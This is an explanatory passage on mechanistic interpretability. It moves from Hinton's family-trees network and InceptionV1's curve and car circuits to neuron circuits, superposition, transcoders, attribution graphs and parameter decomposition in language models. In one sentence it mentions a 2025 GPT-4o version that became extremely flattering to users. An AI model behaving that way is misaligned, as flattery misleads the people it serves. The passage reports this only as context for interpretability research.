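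The same paper also limits the objection. Theiss and colleagues prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, each essential ingredient of the function remains in at least one neuron after all these changes, though it may be copied or rescaled. Choosing the version with the smallest weights can also make the pattern of similarities unique again, with each feature weighted by its contribution to the function. Ordinary training often pushes toward this version because weight decay favors small weights.

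### Knowledge spread over many units

A network's wiring may also be hard to read because the network need not give each concept its own unit. In a semantic network, "canary" is one node and each fact about canaries is a link. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts.

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) had a network learn such patterns on its own. The data were 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer", drawn from two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, of 12 people each. Given a person and a relationship, the network must output the second person. Each of the 24 people has a separate input unit, so the inputs don't encode any similarity between people. These 24 units feed six hidden units, so the network must represent each person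 with six numbers.

After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, Hinton examined the weights into those six units. One unit mainly separated English people from Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The data had no labels for nationality, generation or branch. Hinton did not attribute such a property to any of the other three units.

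None of the six units that encode the first person represented that person's sex, which is surprising in a network that learns about uncles and nieces. Hinton explains that each of the 12 relationships already fixes the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always a woman, so the first person's sex adds nothing. One of the six units that encode the relationship represented only the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that including "spouse" among the relationships would have put more pressure on the network to encode the first person's sex. The hidden units captured properties that helped with these 104 facts and left out the first person's sex, which did not help.

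No single connection in this network stores the fact that Jennifer is Colin's aunt. The unit for generation is active to some degree for most people, so its outgoing weights affect the answers about all of them. A later unit might combine "the first person is old" with "the relationship joins people of the same age" to give "the answer is old". Hinton calls this a micro-inference, and each one is used for many facts. Because of this sharing, the network could answer questions left out of its training. There were four, and it got all of them right in one run and three in another. Learning only direct correlations between people would have failed on these questions, because the first person in each had never appeared with the correct answer during training.

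The family-trees example supports both sides. As the sceptic expects, the facts are not in the links, but three of the six units can be described plainly. The network was tiny, and Hinton added weight decay to make the weights easier to interpret. Without decay, the network learned the facts in 573 passes, so much of the longer run went beyond what the task required. Hinton also noted that scientists would not normally accept a theory made up of a very large number of statistical "laws" that took heavy computation to apply.

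### The complex-systems objection

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that modern language models, with their billions of weights, are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, nonlinear connections. On this view, a trained network's regularities belong to the whole, and it is a mistake to look for them in individual neurons and connections, just as meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking each molecule and psychologists do not explain a decision by adding up neurons. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a similar case, comparing neural networks to other systems in which many identical parts interact nonlinearly.

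Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from compression. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fits in about a kilobyte, a billion times less. If such a short description captured the model's behavior, engineers should be able to build a far smaller model that does the same job. They quote Hinton, who said in a 2018 interview that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. Much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers. A summary loses these cases first, but they matter most for safety because risks often arise in them.

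Hendrycks and Hiscott's third argument is that interpretability research had a poor track record up to May 2025. Saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that drove a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished on a different data set. A Google DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled one task, but those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to steer the model directly. They point out that models often behave much the same after entire layers are removed.

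The compression argument works against a short explanation of a whole model, but it is weaker against a weight graph, which could be enormous and still readable if people can look up the part that matters, as they do with a map or a legal code. The failures are a more serious objection, though several concern single neurons or methods that ignore the weights. The alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer still assumes that meaning exists inside the network, at a larger scale than the single connection.

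Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. Having built them helps less than it seems, because training set the weights. But a researcher can repeat any experiment exactly, which no biologist can do with a cell. Potts concedes that interpretability has had no clear success in safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the flattery.

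Calling a network a complex system also doesn't tell us whether it has readable parts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat networks as complex systems but still look for mechanisms in them, focusing on what evidence would justify claiming to have found one. Similarly, individual neurons in the brain typically respond to random-looking mixtures of things, but Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, argue that this does not rule out structure, because there is a wide range between complete randomness and perfect order.

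### Structure that comes from reducing error

An update rule that ignores meaning can still produce weights that reflect it, which is the most direct answer to the sceptic. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) worked out how the rule changes a transformer's weights early in training on ordinary text. Their simplest result follows from the formula at the start of this section.

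Imagine a model with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and a weight from each word to each possible next word, all starting at zero. It gives every next word the same probability, 1/3,000. The sender for "red" has an activation of 1 when the current word is "red" and 0 otherwise. The receiver for "ball" has an error signal of 1 − 1/3,000 when the next word really is "ball", and −1/3,000 when it is not. Averaged over the whole text, the product of the two is

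share of words that are "red" × (share of the time "ball" follows "red" − 1/3,000)

The weight from "red" to "ball" therefore grows if "ball" follows "red" more often than it would if every word were equally likely, and otherwise falls. At this stage gradient descent behaves much like Hebb's rule, because the error of a network that has learned nothing depends mostly on the target.

Im and colleagues show that the other weights start out as combinations of this statistic and two more. One records which words tend to appear earlier in the same text, linking "fish" to "pond" and "lake". The other records which words can replace each other because they follow the same words, grouping "happy" with "sad" and "angry". Nobody programmed these associations; words with related meanings occur in related contexts, and reducing the error transfers that pattern into the weights.

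The researchers tested the theory on a three-layer transformer without the usual layers of neurons, trained on simple children's stories. After 30 passes through the text, the actual weights still had a similarity of at least 0.9 (out of 1) to the predicted ones. After 100 passes, the similarity was above 0.7 for every set of weights. By then the loss had fallen to 5.35 from 8.00, the value for guessing evenly among 3,000 words. The model had learned something but was still a poor predictor.

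This model is unusually easy to interpret because every row and column of its main weight matrices stands for a word. Ordinary transformers have no such labels, so for Pythia-1.4B, a standard language model with 1.4 billion weights, Im and colleagues compared patterns of association between words instead of the weights themselves. These patterns matched the theory very closely early in training. Later the model moved away from these simple associations, beginning with the earlier layers, as it learned things that word statistics alone do not capture.

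The sceptic is right that nothing in the update rule favors connections between related units, but it doesn't follow that trained weights must be unrelated to meaning. The theory covers the first stage of training and connections between words, but explains much less about hidden neurons in a finished model, whose meanings nobody knows in advance. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly described which mechanisms trained networks contain, and that much work remains on how and why they form.

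## The case that readable wiring forms between neurons

The image classifier InceptionV1 was trained only to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds, but it developed neurons that respond to curves, and its weights show how they do it. In 2020, Olah and colleagues generalized from examples like this. They claimed that networks consist of features, which are often single neurons, that the weights between features form circuits a person can understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks, which they called universality. They described all three claims as speculative.

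The claim about circuits matters most for whether a weight graph is readable. It is about connections that make sense as steps of computation, though in the best-known examples the connected neurons also have related meanings.

### How to read a weight between hidden layers

The weights in the first layer of an image network are easy to interpret because each applies to the red, green or blue value at a known position. To interpret a weight deeper in the network, a reader first has to find out what the two neurons it connects respond to.

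*Visualizing Weights* describes a method that labels each neuron with a picture, called a feature visualization. The researcher makes the picture by adjusting an image until it excites the neuron as strongly as possible. For a curve detector, the result is a picture of curves.

Researchers next pick one sending neuron and one receiving neuron. In a convolutional network, the connection between them has a weight for each position in the receiver's patch of the image, so a five-by-five patch gives a grid of 25 weights. The grid shows where the sender excites or inhibits the receiver. A receiver has too many senders to inspect them all, so researchers usually look at those with the largest weights.

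Sometimes the pattern becomes clear only after multiplying the weights of two successive layers. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects black-and-white patches, and its five strongest inputs all come from neurons that separate black and white from color. Multiplying by the weights of the layer before shows that together these inputs detect the absence of color in the center of the patch.

Multiplying weights across layers can also mislead. Some neurons detect an object's boundary by a change between fine and coarse texture, in either direction. A neuron two layers earlier may excite such a detector through one path and inhibit it through another, so the multiplied weight is close to zero even though the earlier neuron strongly influences the detector.

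### The curve circuit

The mixed3b layer of InceptionV1 contains a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Their main inputs are line detectors and cruder curve detectors from earlier in the network.

When an early curve detector connects to a later one with the same orientation, the positive weights between them lie along an arc shaped like the curve the later neuron detects. The weights around the arc are slightly negative or zero. The later neuron therefore responds to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one.

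As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the later neuron detects an arch in a three-by-three patch of positions. Its weight from the early arch detector is 2 at the three positions on the arch (top center, middle left and middle right) and −1 at the other six. If the image contains an arch, the early detector has an activation of 1 at only those three positions, and the weighted sum is 6. A straight line along the top row produces a weaker activation, say 0.5, at only the three positions in that row, and the weighted sum is 0.5 × (−1 + 2 − 1) = 0.

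Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the arc, so an upside-down arch makes the total negative. When an early detector's orientation differs only slightly from the later neuron's, its positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the two orientations agree more closely. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the later neuron. In the next layer, the curve detectors feed neurons that detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces, where one would expect a curve detector to be useful.

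### The car circuit

The car detector, in the later layer mixed4c, works on the same principle with more complex parts. The window detector excites it from the upper part of its patch and inhibits it from the lower part, and the wheel detector does the reverse. A car-body detector also excites it, mostly from the lower part.

The total therefore depends on how the parts are arranged as well as on whether they are present. A wheel below a window raises the total twice, while the reverse arrangement lowers it twice. A reader can summarize these weights as "a car has windows above and wheels below" and check that against real cars.

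### Testing the reading

People easily see patterns in pictures of weights, so Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve neurons really detect curves. Some concern how the neurons respond to images, including feature visualizations, photographs, drawn curves and rotated images. The others concern the weights: how earlier neurons produce the response, which later neurons use it, and whether a person can rebuild the circuit from the explanation.

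A companion article, *Curve Detectors*, examined one of these neurons in detail. Co-author Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron responded to each. Images that excited the neuron strongly were reliably curves of the right orientation. But the neuron was active in 11% of cases, usually only weakly, and curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its total activation.

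The article attributes the rest to labeling errors and noisy images. When the team visualized which inputs had excited the neuron, they often saw faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This argument is partly circular, since the evidence for the faint curves comes from the neuron's own inputs. Tests with drawn curves gave cleaner results, with activations up to 24 standard deviations above average. The neuron also proved fragile, because barely visible changes in a drawn curve could shift its activation by several standard deviations.

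The strongest test was to rebuild the circuit. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared InceptionV1's curve detectors with ones they had made by hand. The two sets responded similarly to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. A small Python program filled in all the handmade circuit's weights, for hundreds of neurons across five layers (Olah, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*). The algorithm the researchers read off the trained weights is therefore enough to detect curves in much the same way. The trained network could still be doing something more, because the explanation leaves out many small weights.

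Olah also describes a test in which researchers edited the network. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate pathways, which inhibit each other, and a later neuron responds to both. Removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that faced right. This is the result one would expect if the explanation described how the network works, rather than being only a plausible story about its weights.

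### Objections from the same network

The curve and car circuits are selected examples. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers, but added that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network." *Visualizing Weights* says that nobody knows how much of the computation depends on the long tail of small weights. A network could contain a few hundred readable circuits and still do most of its computation in some other way.

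The evidence for universality was also thin. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in four types of image classifier and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects, but they called this evidence anecdotal, and it covered low-level features, not the circuits connecting them. Olah noted that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed to learn few meaningful features. Language models have since provided some support. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same families of neurons in separately trained copies of GPT-2.

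Polysemantic neurons are a more serious problem, and the best evidence comes from the car circuit itself. The next layer spreads the car feature over dog detectors, so a reader who follows the weights forward from the car neuron can no longer track the feature. The network had already separated cars from everything else before it mixed them with dogs, so the mixing is not simply a failure to learn the distinction.

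Even the curve detectors don't fit perfectly into single neurons. The family in mixed3b leaves two wide gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports further curve detectors, spread across several neurons, that fill such gaps.

### Small circuits in language models

Most researchers studying language models concluded that single neurons were the wrong units of analysis and trained substitutes, such as sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity through a larger set of rarely active features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the nonprofit research lab Transluce, argue that the field gave up on neurons too soon.

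Researchers studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 459,000 neurons, makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", the model should rank "are" above "is" as the next word. They scored each neuron by its estimated contribution to this ranking, kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations.

They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness and completeness. Suppose the full model scores "are" 5 points above the alternative, and only 1 point above it when every neuron is set to its average. If the circuit alone gives a gap of 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. If ablating only the circuit gives a gap of 1.4, its completeness score is (1.4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

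About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both, roughly as few units as the researchers needed with sparse autoencoders. This counts a neuron separately for each token where it matters. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse partly because they used the numbers a layer adds to the residual stream instead of the neurons themselves. Each of those numbers mixes contributions from many neurons, and circuits built from them were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues also used a better way to estimate each neuron's contribution, which closed the remaining gap.

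The connections are much harder to read than the neurons. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%, which is too many for a person to follow. Unlike the weights in the curve circuit, each of these connections measures how much one neuron contributes to another on a particular input.

A second example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The automatic method returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, which they named after their roles, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top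 answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

The model therefore contains neurons for the intermediate step, and they affect the answer in the expected way. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, so we can learn little from the diagram about the other 234. The labels are also only approximate. One neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

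### What ablating neurons can prove

The numbers for the verb circuit depend on how the neurons outside it are ablated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that circuits' faithfulness scores vary greatly with seemingly insignificant details of the ablation.

One worry is that errors can cancel. Suppose five neurons contribute 5, 4, −4, 3 and −3 to the model's preference for the right answer, which adds up to 5. Keeping only the first neuron and setting the rest to zero also gives 5, and removing only the first gives 0. The first neuron alone therefore passes as a perfect circuit on both measures, although the other four have strong effects. Removing just the −4 and the −3 would reveal those effects by raising the total to 12.

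A researcher raised this possibility in a comment on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), a post about pruned circuits that look convincing but don't match the original model. The commenter suspected that the recent neuron circuits had the same flaw, but had not checked. The proposed remedy lets an adversary choose which neurons outside the circuit to ablate, and a circuit passes only if no choice does much damage. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their individual contributions instead of searching for a set that gave the right total, which makes the problem less likely. In the example, their method would also pick the neurons contributing 4 and 3.

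Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested a different weakness. The paper starts from a demonstration in which the interpretability company Goodfire asked the model Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and finding it requires thinking of Simba first. Removing a group of 18 neurons made the model answer "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz asked how much such a result reveals about the group, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, which are small enough to test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

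In the first experiment, a small model chose between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for new questions. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because these neurons have nearly the same activation whatever the question. They supply a constant the model relies on, and show no sign of carrying information about specific capitals such as Paris or Stockholm.

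This objection is weak for the verb circuit, because Arora and colleagues set neurons to their averages there, which barely changes a nearly constant neuron. For the Texas circuit, however, they scored neurons against a baseline of zero, so a neuron that is always on could have been among the original 257.

The second experiment used chains such as *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the riddle.

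| Model | Chains where the 12 neurons switched the preferred answer | Of these, chains where two separate subsets each did so | Smallest subset that worked for *The Lion King* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 7 neurons |

Random neurons never switched the answer, so the selected neurons matter. But a few of them were often enough, and in more than half of the chains where the answer switched, two groups with no neuron in common could each switch it. A diagram of one group can therefore be accurate without being the only correct one. Copying activations from an unrelated chain also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the model rather than from supplying "Simba". Yavuz identified groups of neurons but did not trace the connections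 between them.

### Where single neurons are enough

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 transcoders, which replace a layer's neurons and are trained to produce the same output through features that are easier to read. Many of the learned features were copies of single neurons. These copies accounted for about half or more of all feature activity in the models' later layers, but there were few of them in the early layers. The copies were also the only features that reliably reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

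How readable a neuron is also depends on which of its activations one looks at. When Shabalin and Piotrowski used only the texts that activated each neuron most, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. Over the full range of activations, neurons were noticeably harder to interpret. This fits what Cammarata found in the curve detector, where strong activations reliably came from curves and weak ones were much harder to explain.

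Neurons did worst on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and, for each one, looked for a unit whose strongest response was to that phrase. The transcoder had such a unit for 75.6% of the phrases, and the ordinary neurons had one for almost none. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons but uses only some of them for each token, neurons matched 20.1% of the phrases.

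## The case that meaning lies in combinations of neurons and weights

Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoder only imitates a layer's neurons, so the network itself probably represents many of the phrases that no single neuron matched, each as a pattern across many neurons. On this view, a trained network does contain a readable graph, but its nodes and connections are not single neurons and single weights. To find the graph, some researchers have replaced the neurons with learned features, while others have kept the network as it is and split its weights into parts.

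### Why features share neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the first clear demonstration that a trained network can store more features than it has dimensions. They invented the data, so they knew what the features were. Each feature was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the features into fewer dimensions and then recover them:

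hidden values = W × features

recovered features = ReLU(Wᵀ × hidden values + bias)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction representing one feature, and Wᵀ, the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, recovers the features along those directions. Errors on more important features counted for more in the loss.

When five features were always present, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important ones at right angles to each other and ignored the other three. When the features were usually absent, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions, which a version without the ReLU never did.

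An example shows why both the ReLU and the rarity of features matter. Suppose five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and the bias is −0.31. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, reading along its own direction gives 1, reading along its two neighbors gives 0.31 each, and reading along the two far directions gives −0.81 each. After the bias and the ReLU, the network outputs 0.69 for the first feature and 0 for the rest. The 0.69 is too small, but the network has identified the right feature. Now suppose two features that are 144 degrees apart are both present with a value of 1. The network outputs 0 for each of them and 0.31 for the absent feature between them.

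This kind of error is called interference, and it does little harm only if features rarely occur together. If each of the five features is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 2% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is present on half of inputs.

If the two dimensions in this example were neurons, they would be polysemantic. The first would respond positively to three of the five features, even if those three had nothing in common. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a real network may be a noisy, compressed imitation of a much larger one, in which every feature has its own neuron and connections are few. If so, the readable graph would be that of the larger network. They also trained small models that computed absolute values in superposition, which shows that overlapping features can take part in computation as well as storage. But they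 say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that two features can lie at right angles to each other and still not line up with the neurons. If one feature has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the other (−0.6, 0.8), both neurons respond to both features, although the features don't overlap. They therefore define superposition by the feature directions, which must overlap and still be recoverable. With or without superposition, someone who wants one feature per point has to look for directions rather than neurons.

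### Replacing the neurons

Sparse autoencoders find such directions in a layer's activity, but they do not show how one feature produces another. Thousands of neurons may lie between a feature before a layer and a feature after it, and how much a change in the first affects the second depends on which neurons are active on that input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who finds that a feature for Polish surnames switches on some later feature in one sentence. The researcher can't learn from that experiment whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active without the later one.

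A transcoder avoids the problem by standing in for the whole layer of neurons. It computes

feature activations = ReLU(encoder × input + bias)

output = decoder × feature activations + second bias

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream when active. There are usually far more features than dimensions in the stream. Training minimizes the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the real layer's output, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any given input.

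A feature in a later transcoder begins by multiplying the stream by its encoder vector, and the stream already contains the earlier feature's decoder vector. When both features are on the same token, the direct influence of one on the other is therefore

influence = sender's activation × (sender's decoder vector · receiver's encoder vector)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The part in brackets is a virtual weight, like the one between two neurons, and it stays the same for every input. If it is 2 and the sender's activation is 3, the sender adds 6 to the receiver's total.

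In the surname example, a researcher can therefore look up how the Polish feature, whenever it is active, affects the later feature, and which other features feed into the later one. If the two features are on different tokens, an attention head has to carry the influence between them, and the product also includes that head's attention score, which depends on the text.

The same multiplication works between a feature and the starting values of each token in the vocabulary. Without running any text through the model, Dunefsky and colleagues found that one feature in GPT-2 Small connects most strongly to the tokens "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

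Their transcoders were about as readable as sparse autoencoders. They shuffled together 50 random features of each type from a 410-million-parameter model and looked for a pattern in the texts that activated each feature. They found one for 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tested how far fixed weights alone can explain a feature. Their method finds the tokens and earlier features with unusually strong connections to a feature, then checks that those tokens activate it. For features that respond to particular tokens, its descriptions were at least as good as those a language model wrote after reading many example texts. The method fails for features that depend on context, because no list of tokens describes them. The researchers also found it hard to tell meaningful connections from noise,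 because many strong virtual weights are interference weights between features that merely share space.

### Tracing one prompt

A researcher can avoid much of that noise by studying a single prompt and ignoring every feature that is inactive on it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic did this for an 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input at one layer but can add to the output of every later layer of neurons. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.

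With its neurons swapped for these features, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easy ones. This level of disagreement made the modified model a poor guide to the original, so the researchers built a corrected version for each prompt. They added back whatever the transcoder had missed, as "error nodes", and fixed the attention patterns and rescaling steps at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

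Everything between one feature and the next is now simple multiplication and addition, so the total that reaches a feature is the sum of its incoming arrows. Each arrow in this attribution graph has the strength

sender's activation × virtual weight

where the virtual weight now includes the routes through the attention heads.

The 18-layer model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for saying that word's first letter in the right position, and these feed a feature for saying "DAG". To check this, the researchers pushed the features for one word to the negative of their usual activation in the original model. This weakened the features for that word's first letter, and doing it to either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features for saying "DA".

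A second example is how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the graph estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out its last digit, using features for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as one would expect if separate paths handled them. The 8 would make sense if the model had simply added the remaining last digit, 9, to itself, but by the same rule suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, and it gave 91.

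Many of these connections join related features and also make sense as steps of computation. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the points and arrows that most affect the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%. The result can still have hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows. People make the simple diagrams by grouping similar features by hand.

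Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier word "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

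The error nodes have no inputs, so nobody can trace them back. When the model refused a request for malware that a user had typed in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph also omits inactive features, which sometimes matter most. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people and subjects suppress them. If Haiku makes something up because it wrongly treats a name as familiar, the graph doesn't show the features that stayed off.

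A more basic concern is whether the transcoder works like the network it imitates. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the corrected version and the original network in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Their checks on individual circuits were also coarse, since they usually changed whole groups of features at once and picked the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

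Transcoder features can also be too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Features also became more specialized as the transcoder grew. The number and meaning of the points in the graph therefore depend partly on the transcoder size that the researcher chose.

### Splitting the weights

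A transcoder is a different network from the one it replaces, with many more units. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this makes it hard to relate a transcoder's account to the original network's weights, or to work out which weights to change to alter the model's behavior. They instead split the original weights into parts.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

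| | Weights into output 1 | Weights into output 2 | Result for input (2, 2) | Result for input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 3, 1 | 1, −1 | (8, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Part that adds the inputs | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | (8, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Part that subtracts them | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |

The two parts sum to the whole matrix. Each is a rank-one matrix, so it computes a single quantity from the input and outputs it along a single direction. The subtracting part outputs zero on the input (2, 2), and the adding part outputs zero on (1, −1). The weight of 3 is the sum of 2 from one part and 1 from the other, so interpreting it by itself would mix two mechanisms.

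Any matrix can be split into parts in endlessly many ways, most of them meaningless. Parameter decomposition methods look for a split in which the parts sum to the original weights, each part is simple, as few parts as possible are needed for any one input, and the rest can be removed without changing the output.

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) introduced the approach. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) reduced the computation it needs by using rank-one parts of single matrices, called subcomponents. Both dealt mainly with toy models. Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), from 2026, keeps the rank-one parts and applies a stricter test of whether a part is unnecessary.

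For each token, a separate network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is, from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an estimate of 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination with other unnecessary ones, without damaging the output. SPD checked this with random combinations. VPD also uses an adversary, an optimization procedure that searches for the combination of removals that damages the output most. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and the estimates to reduce that damage.

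A single neuron can look like a complete circuit when two opposing subcomponents cancel each other. The adversary guards against this because it can remove one and leave the other.

It also rules out a lookup table, in which each training example has its own set of weights that gives the right output on that example, and all the other sets are declared unnecessary. Such a table would reproduce the model's behavior perfectly without explaining it. If the other sets really were unnecessary, leaving any of them switched on wouldn't change the output, but in the lookup table doing so would ruin the output.

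### "The princess lost her crown"

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on ordinary text. They split its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. Processing a token requires 205 of these on average, or 2.1%. Many have a recognizable role, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but".

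After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. The researchers looked for the subcomponents that mattered for this prediction and used attributions, much like those in a transcoder graph, to trace how information flows between them. Two routes contributed most. In one, subcomponents in layer 0 respond to "princess" and produce something like femaleness, which attention in layer 3 carries forward to "lost". Removing the last subcomponent on this route from the original model changes its top prediction to "his". In the other, subcomponents in layer 2 respond to "lost" as a verb and raise the probability of a pronoun.

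This explanation is satisfying and needs only six subcomponents. The researchers found them by requiring only that they give the right answer by themselves. When the researchers searched again with the adversary, they needed 150 subcomponents.

| Search method | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her", rest removed | Probability of "her", rest partly removed at random | Probability of "her", rest removed by the adversary |
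|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| With the adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents do better than the whole model, which is suspicious. They can produce "her" on their own, but the six-part explanation leaves out many other subcomponents that push toward different words, and still others that hold those back. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand the full graph of 150. They think much of the earlier work on finding circuits likely has the same flaw, because few researchers have tested their circuits this hard.

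The prompt "The prince lost" gave a similar graph with 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also among the 150 in the princess graph. The subcomponents that carry femaleness were missing. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six main subcomponents from the prince graph, the model predicted "his", so the model may treat male pronouns as the default.

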